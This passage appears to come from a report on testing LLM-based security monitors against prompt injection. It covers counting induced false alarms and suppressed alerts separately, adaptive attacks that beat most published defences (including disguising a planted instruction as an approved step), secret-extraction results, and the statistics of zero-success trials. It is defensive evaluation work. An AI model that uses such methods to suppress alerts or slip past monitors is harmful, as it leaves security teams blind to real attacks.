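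Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers perform, because people generally miss more targets when targets are rare. In Bono's trial, 20% of the emails were malicious. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared groups for whom 50% or 86% of the alerts were false. In a real SOC, the share of false alerts can be well above 99%. A SOC can measure how well its analysts detect attacks under real conditions by adding realistic test attacks to the normal queue without telling the analysts which ones they are. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that injects synthetic attacks and compares how accurately analysts report them under different configurations.

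### Measuring each kind of failure separately

A test that reports only an overall attack success rate can make a bad monitor look safe. For example, a filter that rejected every record containing a suspicious word would block nearly all attempts to hide real alerts, but anyone could use those words to stop the monitor from reaching a verdict. A useful test compares the monitor's results on the same records with and without hostile text, and counts each type of failure separately.

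| Failure | Records to test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Induced false alarm | Harmless events | Alerts that appear only when the hostile text is present |
| Suppression | Real attacks that the monitor normally catches | Attacks dismissed, played down or left out of a summary when the text is present |
| No verdict | Both | Refusals, timeouts, unusable answers and shortened inputs, each with its own total |
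| Harmful action | Both | Actions against the wrong target, and failures to act on the right one |

Testing a monitor on both harmless and malicious records prevents it from scoring well by flagging everything. The test should report results separately for labels, summaries and recommendations, because the same text can have no effect on one and be very effective against another. It should also run through the whole monitor, including the parser and the software that handles the model's answers. Testing the model alone would miss cases where it produces a correct warning that the next program discards.

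### Testing with attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against a fixed set of attack texts can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

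In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the best-scoring texts to write new ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. Two of the defences changed only the model's instructions, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, averaged over several defences on a small model. Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack for Progent that disguised the harmful action as a routine step someone had already approved.

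| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking trusted text or repeating the request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Average of several defences on Qwen3 4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Progent on Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent's result is encouraging but doesn't show that such gates can withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the planted instruction made it less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. They also tried only one kind of adaptive attack, which they wrote by hand.

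*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives further support for checks outside the model. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked the answers let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret. However, code can easily search an answer for a known secret, but it can't spot a wrong "harmless" verdict in the same way, because a wrong verdict looks just like a correct one.

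An adaptive test may overstate the risk from an intruder who has no copy of the product to practise on. Running both kinds of test shows how much the monitor's safety depends on keeping its design and answers secret.

### What zero successes can show

A test with no successful attacks does not show that attacks never succeed. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, the blunt override changed none of the 120 labels in each condition. If an attack had a true success rate *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 120 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)^120. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

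*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. At a rate of 2.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.025)^100 ≈ 92%

A tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The trials also have to cover different texts, because a tester who runs one text 3,000 times learns little about any others.

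Real attempts are rarely independent, which usually helps the defender. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. With independent attempts, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, but the success rate after 100 was still 13 times the rate for one. A SOC should therefore estimate how many attempts an attacker can make and report the success rate for that number.

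### Testing the real model

Thousands of trials cost money, so testers may want to replace the model with a simulation. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple one that used success rates from earlier research on prompt injection to predict how an AI analyst would respond. They then compared its predictions with GPT-4o mini's behaviour in all 48 of their test conditions.

The program predicted that blunt overrides would suppress 92% of labels when there was no defence, but they suppressed none. It predicted a rate of 95% for imitated structure in undefended summaries, close to the real rate of 96%, but underestimated how well that attack worked once the summaries had defences.

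| Task | Correlation between predicted and real rates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.22 | 30 percentage points |
| Summaries | 0.42 | 27 percentage points |
| Recommendations | 0.47 | 22 percentage points |

A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the real rates, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The simulation was therefore a poor guide even to which attacks were most dangerous. A SOC that trusted it would have focused on blunt overrides and given too little attention to false authority.

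Simulations are still useful for checking the software around a model, such as whether a refusal reaches the right queue, but measuring how often hostile text works requires testing the real model. The simulation failed partly because it relied on results from older models, and a SOC's own test results will also become outdated. The SOC should repeat the tests whenever the vendor replaces the model, and after any change to the parser, the instructions or the rules that could let new text through.
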